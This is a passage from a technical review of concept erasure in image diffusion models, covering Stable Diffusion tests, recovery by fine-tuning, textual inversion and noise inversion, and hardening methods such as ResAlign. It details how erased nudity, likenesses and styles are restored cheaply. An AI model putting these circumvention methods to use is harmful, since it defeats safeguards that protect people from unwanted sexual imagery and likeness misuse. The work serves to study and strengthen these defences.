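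Fine-tuning rarely made erased objects appear in response to prompts for other objects. The researchers ran about 2,000 prompts for objects they had not erased, and counted the cases in which an erased object appeared after fine-tuning but not before. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 prompts, for SDD with five erased objects. MACE's rates were 0.30% with three erased objects and 0.40% with five, and UCE's were 0.37% and 0.03%. SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had no cases. Rates this low could partly reflect classifier mistakes, although the zeros for three methods suggest that the classifier did not make many.

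An error of this size hardly matters for cars. If the rate were similar for sexual content, it could matter, because someone who generates a thousand pictures from harmless prompts would see a few sexual ones they had not asked for. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured such unrequested appearances only for objects.

### A linear model of accidental return

To find out why a concept returns, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model in which a single matrix W replaces the whole denoising network. A noisy picture is

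x_t = √α × x₀ + √(1 − α) × ε

where x₀ is a fine-tuning picture, ε is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture is left. The model predicts the noise as W x_t, and training reduces the average of |W x_t − ε|².

The argument uses two subspaces, which are sets of directions such as a line or a plane through the origin. The erased concept occupies the subspace C, and the updates from the fine-tuning pictures span the subspace S. The projections P_C and P_S keep only the part of a vector that lies in C and S, respectively. Perfect erasure means P_C W = 0, so the model predicts no noise in the concept's directions.

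The overlap between the two subspaces is

γ = the smallest eigenvalue of P_S P_C P_S

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. The main result is a lower bound on the gradient, the quantity that determines each training update:

size of the gradient's part in C ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

If γ is greater than zero, fine-tuning changes the weights in the erased directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the erased concept will inevitably return to some degree whenever S and C overlap, and that a little overlap is likely in a space with many dimensions.

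Suppose the space has two dimensions, C is the horizontal axis and S is a line at 80 degrees to it. A vector of length 1 along S has a horizontal part of cos 80° = 0.174, so the squared overlap is 0.174² = 0.03. With α at 0.5, the bound is 2 × 0.707 × 0.174 = 0.25. If S were at 90 degrees to C, the bound would be zero.

However, 0.03 is not the smallest eigenvalue in this example. P_S maps any vector perpendicular to S to zero, so P_S P_C P_S has two eigenvalues, 0.03 and 0, and γ is 0 by the paper's definition. γ is also 0 whenever S does not fill the whole space. The bound then guarantees only that the gradient is at least zero, which is always true.

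The obvious repair is to consider only vectors in S, which gives the intended 0.03. This works when S is a single line, but not when S has more dimensions than C. If S is a plane in three-dimensional space and C is a line, the plane always contains a direction perpendicular to the line, so the smallest eigenvalue is again zero, however strongly the plane's other directions overlap with C. Fine-tuning on 250 varied pictures probably produces updates in more directions than a single erased celebrity occupies, so the smallest eigenvalue would normally be zero. The bound does not prove that any overlap is enough.

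A lemma in the paper's appendix implies a stronger result that does not involve S. If P_C W = 0, the gradient's part in C is at least 2√(1 − α), whatever the fine-tuning pictures show. In the example, this bound is 1.41 instead of 0.25, and it stays at 1.41 even when the two lines are perpendicular. The gradient has this part because the noise points in every direction, so a model that never predicts noise along C has an error on any training set, which training corrects.

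Correcting that mistake does not necessarily bring the concept back. If the fine-tuning pictures have no content along C, everything in those directions is noise, so the model learns to remove all of it and draws nothing where the original model drew the concept. The lemma shows that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs a perfect erasure in this simple model, but whether the concept returns depends on the fine-tuning pictures.

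The second result concerns how far the weights move. Following the appendix, the change in W along C is at least

√(1 − α) × √γ / (α × λ + 1 − α)

where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures in the erased directions. The version in the main text is twice as large, but the appendix does not support the extra factor. With α at 0.9 and γ at 0.03, the bound is 0.055 if λ is 1 and 0.29 if λ is 0.1. A weak pull can therefore cause a large change in directions in which the new pictures hardly vary, because few of them resist it. The proof covers an update of the best possible length, so a cautious user with a low learning rate would move the weights less at each step.

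Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may not carry over to real, nonlinear networks. The linear model also leaves out prompts and the erasure method, and it assumes that every erasure is perfect. It therefore can't explain why ESD ended at 95.0% and UCE at 0.4% when both were tested on the same 100 celebrities.

### Why UCE resists one kind of fine-tuning and not the other

Three groups, including those of Suriyakumar and George, found that UCE changes little when the fine-tuning pictures leave out the erased concept. The third group, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), erased guns in *Erased but Recoverable* and then used DreamBooth to teach the model a dog from four pictures. The share of pictures showing guns rose from 2% to 24% when ESD had been used for the erasure, but only from 8% to 10% with UCE. In Liu and Zhang's experiment, however, DreamBooth on pictures of the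 erased object itself raised UCE's rate from 11.24% to 58.25%. These results do not conflict, because only Liu and Zhang fine-tuned on the erased concept.

General damage to the model does not seem to explain UCE's resistance. Erasing 100 concepts with UCE can badly harm a model, and a model that cannot draw anyone would also fail to draw the erased celebrities. But Suriyakumar and colleagues got the same result when UCE had erased only five or ten celebrities, with rates of 0.4% or less after fine-tuning. They also tested UCE more severely than the other methods. Fine-tuning with an adapter, as they did for the others, brought nothing back, so they tried fine-tuning every parameter and, separately, only the cross-attention layers that UCE edits, but neither made much difference.

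They suggest that MACE may be easier to undo because it redirects the words around the concept's name and then adds a round of training, while UCE redirects the name itself.

The toy example used earlier to explain UCE makes the point concrete. UCE had changed the row of weights from (3, 1) to (2, 1.75), so that the erased artist, with the embedding (1, 0), produced 2 instead of 3. A training step on such a row adds a multiple of the input's embedding to it. The effect on three kinds of training is as follows:

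- Training on the unlisted artist, (0, 1), changes only the second number. The erased artist's output stays at exactly 2.
- Training on the preserved artist, (0.6, 0.8), changes both numbers. If the new pictures call for an output of 3.1 instead of 2.6, the row becomes (2.3, 2.15) and the erased artist's output rises to 2.3. If they call for 2.1, it falls to 1.7. The change can go either way.
- Training on the erased artist's own pictures, which call for an output of 3, turns the row into (3, 1.75) and undoes the erasure completely.

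Real embeddings overlap more than those in the example, and fine-tuning usually changes other parts of the network too. Still, the example suggests why training on unrelated pictures makes small, random changes to UCE's edit, while training on pictures of the concept steadily weakens it.

ESD may be more fragile because it also damages concepts it was not meant to erase. Fine-tuning on other objects would then repair that damage by moving the weights back towards the original model, which would also revive the erased concept. UCE left other objects intact, so there was little to repair. MACE falls between the two. It did some damage to other celebrities, and 39.1% of the pictures of erased celebrities became recognisable again after fine-tuning. No one has tested this explanation directly, and three methods are too few to establish it.

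The choice of layers also seems to matter. Aladawi and colleagues found that Van Gogh's style came back after ESD-u but not after ESD-x, the variant that changes only cross-attention. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights as ESD-u and so reverses it more directly. That cannot be the whole reason, because UCE's edit persisted even when Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained exactly the layers that contain it.

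In an open model, UCE's resistance protects only against restoring a concept by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that no method of changing the weights, including their own, guarantees that a concept will stay erased if someone trains the model on it.

### A return that costs nothing extra

When fine-tuning accidentally brings back an erased concept, the user pays only for the fine-tuning they wanted anyway. This can happen without pictures of the concept, a special training method, bad intentions or any knowledge that the developer erased something.

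Ordinary fine-tuning is an unreliable way to bring a concept back deliberately. The user cannot choose what returns, the results depend on the erasure method, and fine-tuning on pictures of the concept works much better. The exception is when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers without giving them the weights. Kim and colleagues point out that such companies filter customers' training pictures for harmful content. A set of cartoons would pass such a filter, so filtering does not prevent this kind of return.

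Fine-tuning instead creates work for anyone who wants to keep the safeguard, because they would have to test the model again after each round and would need to know what the developer erased. Ordinary prompts may not reveal that the concept has returned. After Li, Xiong and colleagues trained a dog adapter on the model from which ESD had erased guns, ordinary prompts produced a gun only 6% of the time, up from 2%, while adversarial prompts succeeded 60% of the time, up from 20%.

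## Tests of what remains inside an erased model

There are two possible reasons why an erased concept is so easy to restore. The concept may be hidden, meaning that the model can still draw it but no longer does so when a prompt names it. Or the concept may be absent, meaning that the model would have to learn it again, but image generators may be able to learn almost any concept from a few pictures.

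If restoration is cheap because concepts are hidden, a more thorough erasure would make it more expensive. If generators learn any concept cheaply, even a perfect erasure would add little to the cost. Both explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results for some tests:

| Test | Hidden concept | Absent concept |
|---|---|---|
| New input, weights unchanged | The model can draw it | The model cannot draw it |
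| Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures | It may return | It does not return |
| Fine-tuning on pictures of the concept | It returns faster than a model that never knew it could learn it | The model needs about as long as one that never knew it |

The last row is the only one that compares costs, and it requires a model that never knew the concept.

### A new word for an erased concept

The earliest broad test, reported in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), used textual inversion, which adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary. Training adjusts the word's embedding until the model reproduces a few example pictures when prompted with that word, while the model's weights stay fixed. An embedding has only hundreds of numbers, so it can store little about what a church looks like, but it can direct the model to something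 it is already able to draw.

Pham and colleagues tested seven methods that had appeared by September 2023. Five change the model's weights (ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts). Forget-Me-Not weakens the model's attention to the concept's name, and Ablating Concepts trains the model to draw something more general in its place. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer each picture away from the concept during generation. Training used six pictures for a style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object. It took 1,000 steps on an A100 in most cases and 5,000 for people.

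The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, first with its ordinary name and then with the new word.

| Method | Ten objects | Two celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | 90.9 |
| ESD | 0.2 → 60.1 | 0.4 → 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 → 59.4 | 0 → 62.3 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 → 40.3 | 4.8 → 67.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 → 44.6 | 0.3 → 47.0 |
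| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 → 45.5 | 1.9 → 76.6 |
| Negative prompts | 28.6 → 76.2 | 44.7 → 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 → 79.5 | 5.0 → 72.3 |

For the five methods that change the weights, the average for objects rose from about 4% to 50%. Artistic styles also came back. Fifty people rated how well pictures matched an artist's real works on a five-point scale, and their average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.85.

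Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure works like a filter on the input and gives "a false sense of security". As evidence, they report that a word learned on an erased model also produced the concept in the original model. But their claim that all seven methods can be fully circumvented is too strong. After UCE, the new word brought back golf balls in only 18.6% of pictures and tench in 20.6%. After Selective Amnesia, the average number of detections for each type of exposed body part rose only from 2.5 to 5. After Forget-Me-Not, the word also failed for some objects, but the altered models were bad at drawing unrelated things too.

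Recovering an erased concept through textual inversion would be weak evidence that the model had kept it if the method could also teach entirely new concepts. Pham and colleagues tested this by training two small generators on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on only nine. They also compared concepts that were probably common in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts that were probably absent from it. In both experiments, textual inversion worked much worse for the missing concepts.

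Adversarial prompts also bring back many erased concepts, though usually less often than a new embedding.

### Starting noise that reproduces a picture

An attacker can also change the random noise that a picture starts from. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) ran the generation process backwards on existing pictures of erased concepts to find noise that would lead to each one. They then gave the erased model this noise and the picture's caption, and compared the result with the original. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, though not every combination.

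The erased models reproduced the pictures well. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel error, was at least 25 decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1, 25 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also checked whether the noise was of a kind that the model might receive in normal use. For a latent image of 16,384 numbers, the negative logarithm of the probability density of noise z is

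−log p(z) = 15,056 + |z|² / 2

where |z| is the length of z. Random noise nearly always has a length close to 128, the square root of 16,384, which gives a value of about 23,250. In one example, the noise that reproduced a church had a value of 23,050.

The researchers scored this by comparing erased concepts with ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means the noise for both kinds of picture is equally far from typical random noise, and a higher score means the erased concept's noise is less typical. The highest score among the erased models was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, while their illustration of a successful erasure scores 43. Many erased models scored about the same as the unmodified one. The researchers also found at least ten clearly different starting noises for each picture they tried, so blocking a single one would not help.

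These results are weaker evidence for hidden concepts than they may seem. The formula depends only on the length of z, so noise counts as "likely" if its length is ordinary. A user has almost no chance of drawing those particular 16,384 numbers at random, and an attacker can find them only by starting with a finished picture of the concept.

The method can also partly reproduce meaningless pictures. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and found noise from which a model with churches erased generated the shuffled picture. After they put the squares back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than at the start. Presumably nobody had trained the model on shuffled churches, so it may reproduce pictures of things it doesn't know. The researchers point out that the reproduction was much worse, at 15 decibels,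 and that the noise was less typical, with a value of 23,890. But without the same test on a model that had never seen a church, it is unclear how much of the success with ordinary pictures depends on knowing the concept.

### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Erasure methods differ in how much of a concept they leave in the model. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways erasure can work. A method may steer the model away from the concept when the prompt names it, which leaves what the model learned about the concept largely intact. Or it may make pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input, so the model draws something similar instead. The researchers are a different group from the one behind MACE and include Rohit Gandikota, who led the development of ESD and UCE.

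The tests covered ten objects and three artistic styles, each erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Four of the methods were UCE, RECE and both variants of ESD. The other three are more destructive. Gradient ascent trains the model to draw the concept worse. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model to resist them.

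The researchers then looked for the concept in several ways. They learned a new embedding, as Pham and colleagues had done. They used the original model for the first five of 50 denoising steps and the erased model for the rest. They also added extra noise after each step, which can move a picture off the path on which the erased model avoids the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

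| Method | Ordinary prompt | New embedding | Picture begun by original | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

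All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but with the new embedding, recognition rates range from 0.6% to 71.2% depending on the method. The three destructive methods left much less of the erased concepts to find, but they also damaged the model's pictures of other things.

No single test was enough to classify a method. When the original model carried out ten steps instead of five, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. The task-vector method resisted the new embedding, but when the researchers hid part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the model filled the gap with a recognisable continuation of the painting. Some tests also make the erased concept much easier to produce. For example, a picture begun by the original model may already contain the outline of a church. In the extra-noise test, the researchers made several attempts and kept the picture that best matched the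 concept's name, so the rates overstate how often a concept would appear by chance.

Lu and colleagues also varied the strength of the erasure and examined what the model generated in place of the erased concept. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to produce similar replacement images, while ESD produced more varied ones, much like those from an empty prompt. This fits the distinction between destroying a concept and steering the model away from it, although they note that steering can also produce a consistent replacement.

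The amount of knowledge left in a model does not predict whether a concept will return by accident. A new embedding recovered more from UCE than from any other method in the table, yet UCE's erasure changed least when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned erased models on other material. UCE's change applies to the concept's name, so a new word avoids it completely. A concept can therefore be well hidden from ordinary users but easy for an attacker to reach.

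Destroying a concept should make deliberate restoration more expensive, but Lu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to find out.

### What the changed weights reveal

An erased model can reveal what its developer removed, even if the concept is gone. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes TRACER, which identifies erased concepts by comparing the erased model's weights with the original's. It does this without generating images or needing information about the erasure method.

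TRACER subtracts the original weights from the erased ones and finds which inputs the changes affect most. It then scores each word in a list by how much of the change its embedding explains. It selects the best word and repeats the search on the part of the change still unexplained, usually stopping when the best remaining candidate no longer stands out.

The toy example for UCE shows the principle. Erasing the first artist changed the row of weights from (3, 1) to (2, 1.75), a difference of (−1, 0.75). The share of this change that an artist with an embedding x of length 1 explains is

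share = (x · difference)² / |difference|²

For the erased artist, (1, 0), the share is 1 / 1.5625 = 64%. For the preserved artist, (0.6, 0.8), it is zero, and for the unlisted artist, (0, 1), it is 36%. The erased artist has the largest share, but the unlisted artist's is also high because UCE accidentally changed that artist's output. TRACER's actual calculation also corrects for differences between layers and for features common to many words.

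Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if TRACER identified every erased concept and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was correct every time when UCE had erased up to 20 objects, MACE up to ten, or ESD one or three. When ESD had erased five, it was correct 94% of the time. It also identified every set of one or three objects that EraseAnything had removed from FLUX.1. The analysis took seconds. Comparing pictures from the two models took far longer and found only 16% of the concepts when ESD had erased five.

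TRACER detects the edit that erased a concept, so its success doesn't show that the model can still draw the concept. Even if a developer destroyed a concept completely, the change in the weights could still identify it. The method also requires the original model, from which nothing has been erased, so an attacker gains only the list of concepts the developer removed. Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that erases people's likenesses for privacy reasons. The list would identify those people, which the original model alone would not do.

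The same list could help a company that fine-tunes an erased model and wants to check afterwards that the safeguard still works.

### Teaching art to a model trained on photographs

The tests so far show that many erased concepts remain hidden in the model, but not that this is why they are easy to restore. To find out, researchers also need to measure how hard it is to teach a model a concept it has never seen. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for artistic styles. To test whether a model could learn to paint without first seeing other people's paintings, they trained one from scratch, almost entirely on photographs.

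The model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, has much the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ren and colleagues started with a collection of photographs and removed any whose captions mentioned art or whose CLIP embeddings were too close to art-related terms, which left 9.1 million. One of them checked a random 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found art in 71, mostly sculptures and logos, but no paintings. A sample of the same size taken before filtering had 315 pictures with art. They estimate that about a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork. They also replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, which was trained only on text, because CLIP might have brought in visual knowledge of art.

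Ren and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist, 22 on average. Training took 1,000 steps with five pictures per step. One part of the objective trained the adapter to reproduce the artist's style, and another penalised changes to pictures whose prompts did not ask for that style.

The adapters enabled the photograph-trained model to imitate artists' styles. Ren and colleagues had 42 people compare pairs of pictures with an artist's real works. People preferred the adapted model's style in 76.2% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4, partly because the adapter had been trained on the artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name. When Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion and used both models to restyle existing pictures, people rated the two about equally. In that test, Stable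 Diffusion gained little visible advantage from having been trained on a vast amount of art.

Methods that do not change the weights did worse than the adapter on the photograph-trained model. Textual inversion, using the same paintings as the adapter, failed to find Van Gogh's style in that model, though it succeeded with Stable Diffusion 1.4. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture without training, also depended on prior exposure to art. Its style score was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the photograph-trained model, where the adapter scored 0.34.

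These results support Pham and colleagues' use of textual inversion to test for hidden concepts. The adapter's success shows that fine-tuning is not a suitable test, because it can produce a convincing Van Gogh whether or not the model has seen a painting. However, the evidence covers only styles, and photographs already contain many of the colours, shapes and textures that painters use. It might be harder to teach a model to draw an object it had never seen, such as a French horn.

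### Comparing the two costs

To teach a new style, Ren and colleagues trained each adapter on 5,000 pictures, counting repeats. Li and colleagues restored Van Gogh's style to models erased with ESD, UCE and two other methods. After 100 training steps with one picture each, the style returned in more than 80% of generated pictures. The new style therefore took 50 times as many training pictures, as one would expect if the erased models had retained Van Gogh's style.

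The difference in cost is probably smaller than a factor of 50. Ren and colleagues used a fixed number of steps and did not report the smallest number that would work. Li and colleagues used training pictures that may be easier to relearn than real paintings. They also used a lenient classifier test, while Ren and colleagues used human judges and a measure of similarity.

The difference in cost is small. At the speed of Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth runs, assuming they used one picture per step, 5,000 pictures would take about 41 minutes, or 50 to 70 cents at the rental price used earlier. The penalty on other pictures requires additional predictions and might double that. A new style would then cost at most about $1.40 in computing, compared with a few cents for a hidden one.

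Teaching a new style may take more skill. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, the average style score fell from 0.29 to 0.14 without the penalty, so a standard adapter recipe might have given poor results. Finding and captioning about 20 suitable paintings also takes time, although a famous painter's works are easy to find.

For artistic styles, better erasure could raise the computing cost from cents to perhaps a dollar. Nobody has published a similar comparison for nudity. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer filtered its training data, is closer to a model without that concept, but it could still generate some nude images.

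### Attempts at a fair test

A fair test would be to fine-tune two models, one with the concept erased and one never trained on it, using the same pictures and number of steps, and compare how quickly each learns the concept.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, tested what remains after erasure in small variational autoencoders, a simpler kind of image generator. They used their method, UNO, to stop a model trained on handwritten digits from drawing the digit 1 and a model trained on faces from drawing male ones. For each, they trained a comparison model from scratch without the erased class, then retaught the class to both models with the same 20 pictures and 50 training steps.

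The erased digit model relearned the digit 1 more slowly than the model that had never been trained on a 1, while the erased face model relearned male faces faster than its comparison model. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digit was gone but that information about male faces remained. The models had only 0.6 million and 8.7 million parameters, so the results may not apply to Stable Diffusion, whose U-Net is about a hundred times larger than the face model.

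An erased model can be harder to teach than one that never knew the concept. Tests on image classifiers also show this. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied an existing relearning attack to classifiers for a small picture collection. Classifiers that had never seen one class then recognised about 66% of its pictures on average, compared with 24% for classifiers from which a method called SCRUB had removed the class. On a collection with more classes, the averages were much closer, at 70% and 63%. Erasure may push the weights away from the concept, so further training first has to reverse that change.

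For large generators, the evidence is less direct. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that an erased model retrained on nude pictures of men could also draw nude women again, and presents this as recall because the retraining pictures contained no women. This result is a reasonable sign of hidden knowledge, but a model never trained on nudity might also generalise from men to women to some extent, and the experiment did not test one. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion models relearned concepts at similar speeds after different erasure methods when trained with Adam, a common optimiser. Either those methods leave similar amounts of knowledge behind, or the generator learns so quickly that the differences barely affect relearning speed.

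Mandal and Gottwald did not repeat their comparison on a large diffusion model because of the cost. Blank Canvas Diffusion could already serve as the model trained without paintings, but a researcher would still have to train a second model on the same photographs plus paintings, then erase one painter's style from it. Training Blank Canvas Diffusion took 11,432 A100 hours, so at $5 an hour the second model would cost about $57,000.

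## Experiments with erasure built to resist fine-tuning

Ordinary concept erasure makes a model safe as released. Since 2024, several groups have tried to find weights that stay safe after further training by others. To do this, a developer can simulate later fine-tuning while erasing the concept, restrict the directions in which the weights move, or keep the erasure out of parts of the network that fine-tuning tends to preserve.

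Pan, Gao and colleagues made an early attempt in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. Their method pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmless and explicit pictures to make the explicit ones harder to relearn. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of this method. The FID (lower is better) rose from 16.90 to 31.69 with one version and to 47.21 with the other. After fine-tuning on harmless pictures, both versions produced more sexual images than plain ESD did.

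### Simulating an attack during erasure

An erased model can still draw harmless things related to the erased concept, such as skin in the case of nudity, and this makes the concept easier to relearn. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to make fine-tuning on the erased concept also damage the model's ability to draw these related things. Each step of their method, Meta-Unlearning, fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the erased concept, measures how well the copy draws both the concept and the harmless things, and changes the original weights so that the next copy would do worse at both.

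For a short simulated attack with step size τ, training minimises approximately

−L + τ × |g|² + τ × ζ × (g · r)

L is the model's error on the erased concept, g is the gradient of that error, r is the gradient of the error on harmless pictures, and ζ (zeta) is a chosen weight. The first term keeps the error on the concept high. The second shrinks g, the gradient an attacker follows to relearn the concept. The third pushes g and r in opposing directions, so that learning the concept damages the model's knowledge of harmless pictures. Gao and colleagues call this damage self-destruction.

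Suppose g is (2, 0), r is (−1, 1) and the attacker takes a step of size 0.1. The error on the concept falls by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the error on harmless pictures rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If hardening shrinks g to (1, 0), the same step lowers the error on the concept by only 0.1. But the formula gives the slope only at the start of the attack, and after many steps the attacker reaches weights that the simulation did not cover.

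Gao and colleagues applied Meta-Unlearning to six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, three made with ESD and one each with SDD, UCE and RECE. They then fine-tuned the models either on explicit pictures generated by FLUX.1 or on pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. The table shows their results averaged over the six versions. Each percentage is the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity, which was 97.2% for the original model.

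| Fine-tuning | Ordinary erasure | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| 300 steps on harmless pictures | 14.8% | 5.0% |
| 300 steps on explicit pictures, several prompts | 39.6% | 28.9% |
| 300 steps on explicit pictures, one prompt | 47.2% | 32.3% |

Hardening cut the accidental return of nudity by about two thirds and its deliberate restoration by about a quarter to a third. The self-destruction was partly temporary. After one step of fine-tuning on explicit images, a hardened model prompted for a woman drew nothing human. Its pictures of women improved over the next 11 steps but stayed fairly low in quality. Simulating longer attacks did not help, as the nudity rate after fine-tuning on explicit images was 32.4% with five simulated steps and 26.8% with one.

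Li, Gu and colleagues also simulate fine-tuning in their method, ResAlign, but each simulated run uses a random combination of pictures, learning rate, optimiser and length (5 to 30 steps). The run trains either the full model or an adapter. ResAlign penalises both the harmful content the model produces before the simulated run and the increase after it.

The difficulty is to work out how a change in the starting weights would alter the weights at the end of a run. Tracing this through every step takes a great deal of memory. Because most runs end close to where they began, ResAlign treats the final weights θ′ as those that minimise

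error on the new pictures at θ′ + |θ′ − θ|² / 2

where θ stands for the starting weights. Take a model with a single weight and an error of 0.25 × (θ′ − m)², where m is the value that suits the new pictures best. The minimum is at θ′ = (θ + 0.5m) / 1.5, so moving the start by 1 moves the end by 0.67. ResAlign finds this number by repeated correction. In the example, each new estimate is 1 minus half the previous one, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. ResAlign stops after five rounds, as here. Li, Gu and colleagues believe that Meta-Unlearning is less accurate because it sets this number to 1, although Gao and colleagues describe calculating the full dependence.

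Li, Gu and colleagues erased sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on one of two sets of pictures. One came from DreamBench++, a collection of people and artistic styles whose publisher certifies that it contains nothing harmful. The other came from DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures that Stable Diffusion users generated. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet found sexual content when the models generated from 931 I2P prompts. The figure for the original model was 36.0%.

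| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| Meta-Unlearning | — | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

RECE, which was not designed to survive fine-tuning, held up better than Meta-Unlearning. Fine-tuning here also changed the text encoder, and AdvUnlearn lost most of its effect after training on DiffusionDB, even though those pictures were supposed to be harmless. This helps explain AdvUnlearn's 72.5% erasure rate in the Van Gogh adapter test, where training did not change its hardened text encoder.

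ResAlign's advantage depends on its basic training objective as well as on the simulation. That objective, gradient ascent, makes the model worse at drawing sexual content, so it produces distorted, mosaic-like pictures when a prompt asks for such content. With ESD's gentler objective instead, ResAlign started at 6.1% and ended at 8.2% and 11.8% on the two sets. With gradient ascent but no simulated fine-tuning, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. Simulating a single fixed kind of run lowered it only to 18.3%, varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to the final 1.9%. Varying the simulated runs therefore mattered more than simulation alone. Some of these runs used pictures from DiffusionDB, though not the ones in the test, so the test on that collection was not entirely new to the model.

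Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that ResAlign works by finding a flat region, in which moving the weights hardly changes how much harmful content the model produces. For a small random move of size σ in a model with d weights, they calculate that harm rises on average by

σ² / (2d) × the sum of the curvatures

The curvature describes how quickly the slope steepens. The slope itself cancels out of the formula because random moves go uphill as often as downhill. But an attacker who trains on explicit pictures follows the slope, so the argument applies better to the accidental return of an erased concept than to its deliberate restoration.

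### Restricting the direction of the update

Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU) further trains a model after another method has erased a concept from it. Aladawi and colleagues adapted it from image classifiers. The developer chooses "retain concepts" that look like the erased one, such as ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs for a golf ball. PGU runs prompts for these concepts through the U-Net and records the inputs to each layer. It then finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in these inputs and trains the model for 100 steps, removing from every update the part that lies in those directions.

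Suppose a layer has the weights (2, 1.75) and the retain concepts produce inputs only along (0, 1). If a training step would change the weights by (0.5, 0.4), PGU reduces the change to (0.5, 0). The new weights are (2.5, 1.75), and the layer's output for the retain concepts stays at 1.75.

PGU starts from the same idea as the subspace argument for accidental return, that fine-tuning can revive a concept when the new pictures share directions with it. But PGU restricts only the developer's updates. A user who later fine-tunes the model can change both numbers in the example, because nothing in the released file removes part of the user's update. Aladawi and colleagues nevertheless write that PGU "ensures that subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the achieved erasure".

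Their results contradict this. They fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the kind of sequence that George and colleagues had used, in ten stages (numbered 0 to 9) from 50 pictures to 500. They used the same two thresholds for counting a concept as returned, one of which is a classifier detection rate of at least 30%. The table gives the first stage at which the concept returned.

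| Erased model | Without PGU | With PGU | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, golf ball | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | 75.0% → 40.0% |
| ESD-x, golf ball | Stage 4 | Stage 4 | 55.0% without PGU |
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | Stage 6 | No return | 71.4% → 28.6% |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | No return | No return | 19% → 14% |
| UCE, Van Gogh | No return | No return | 24% → 14% |
| Receler, golf ball | No return | No return | 20% → 25% |

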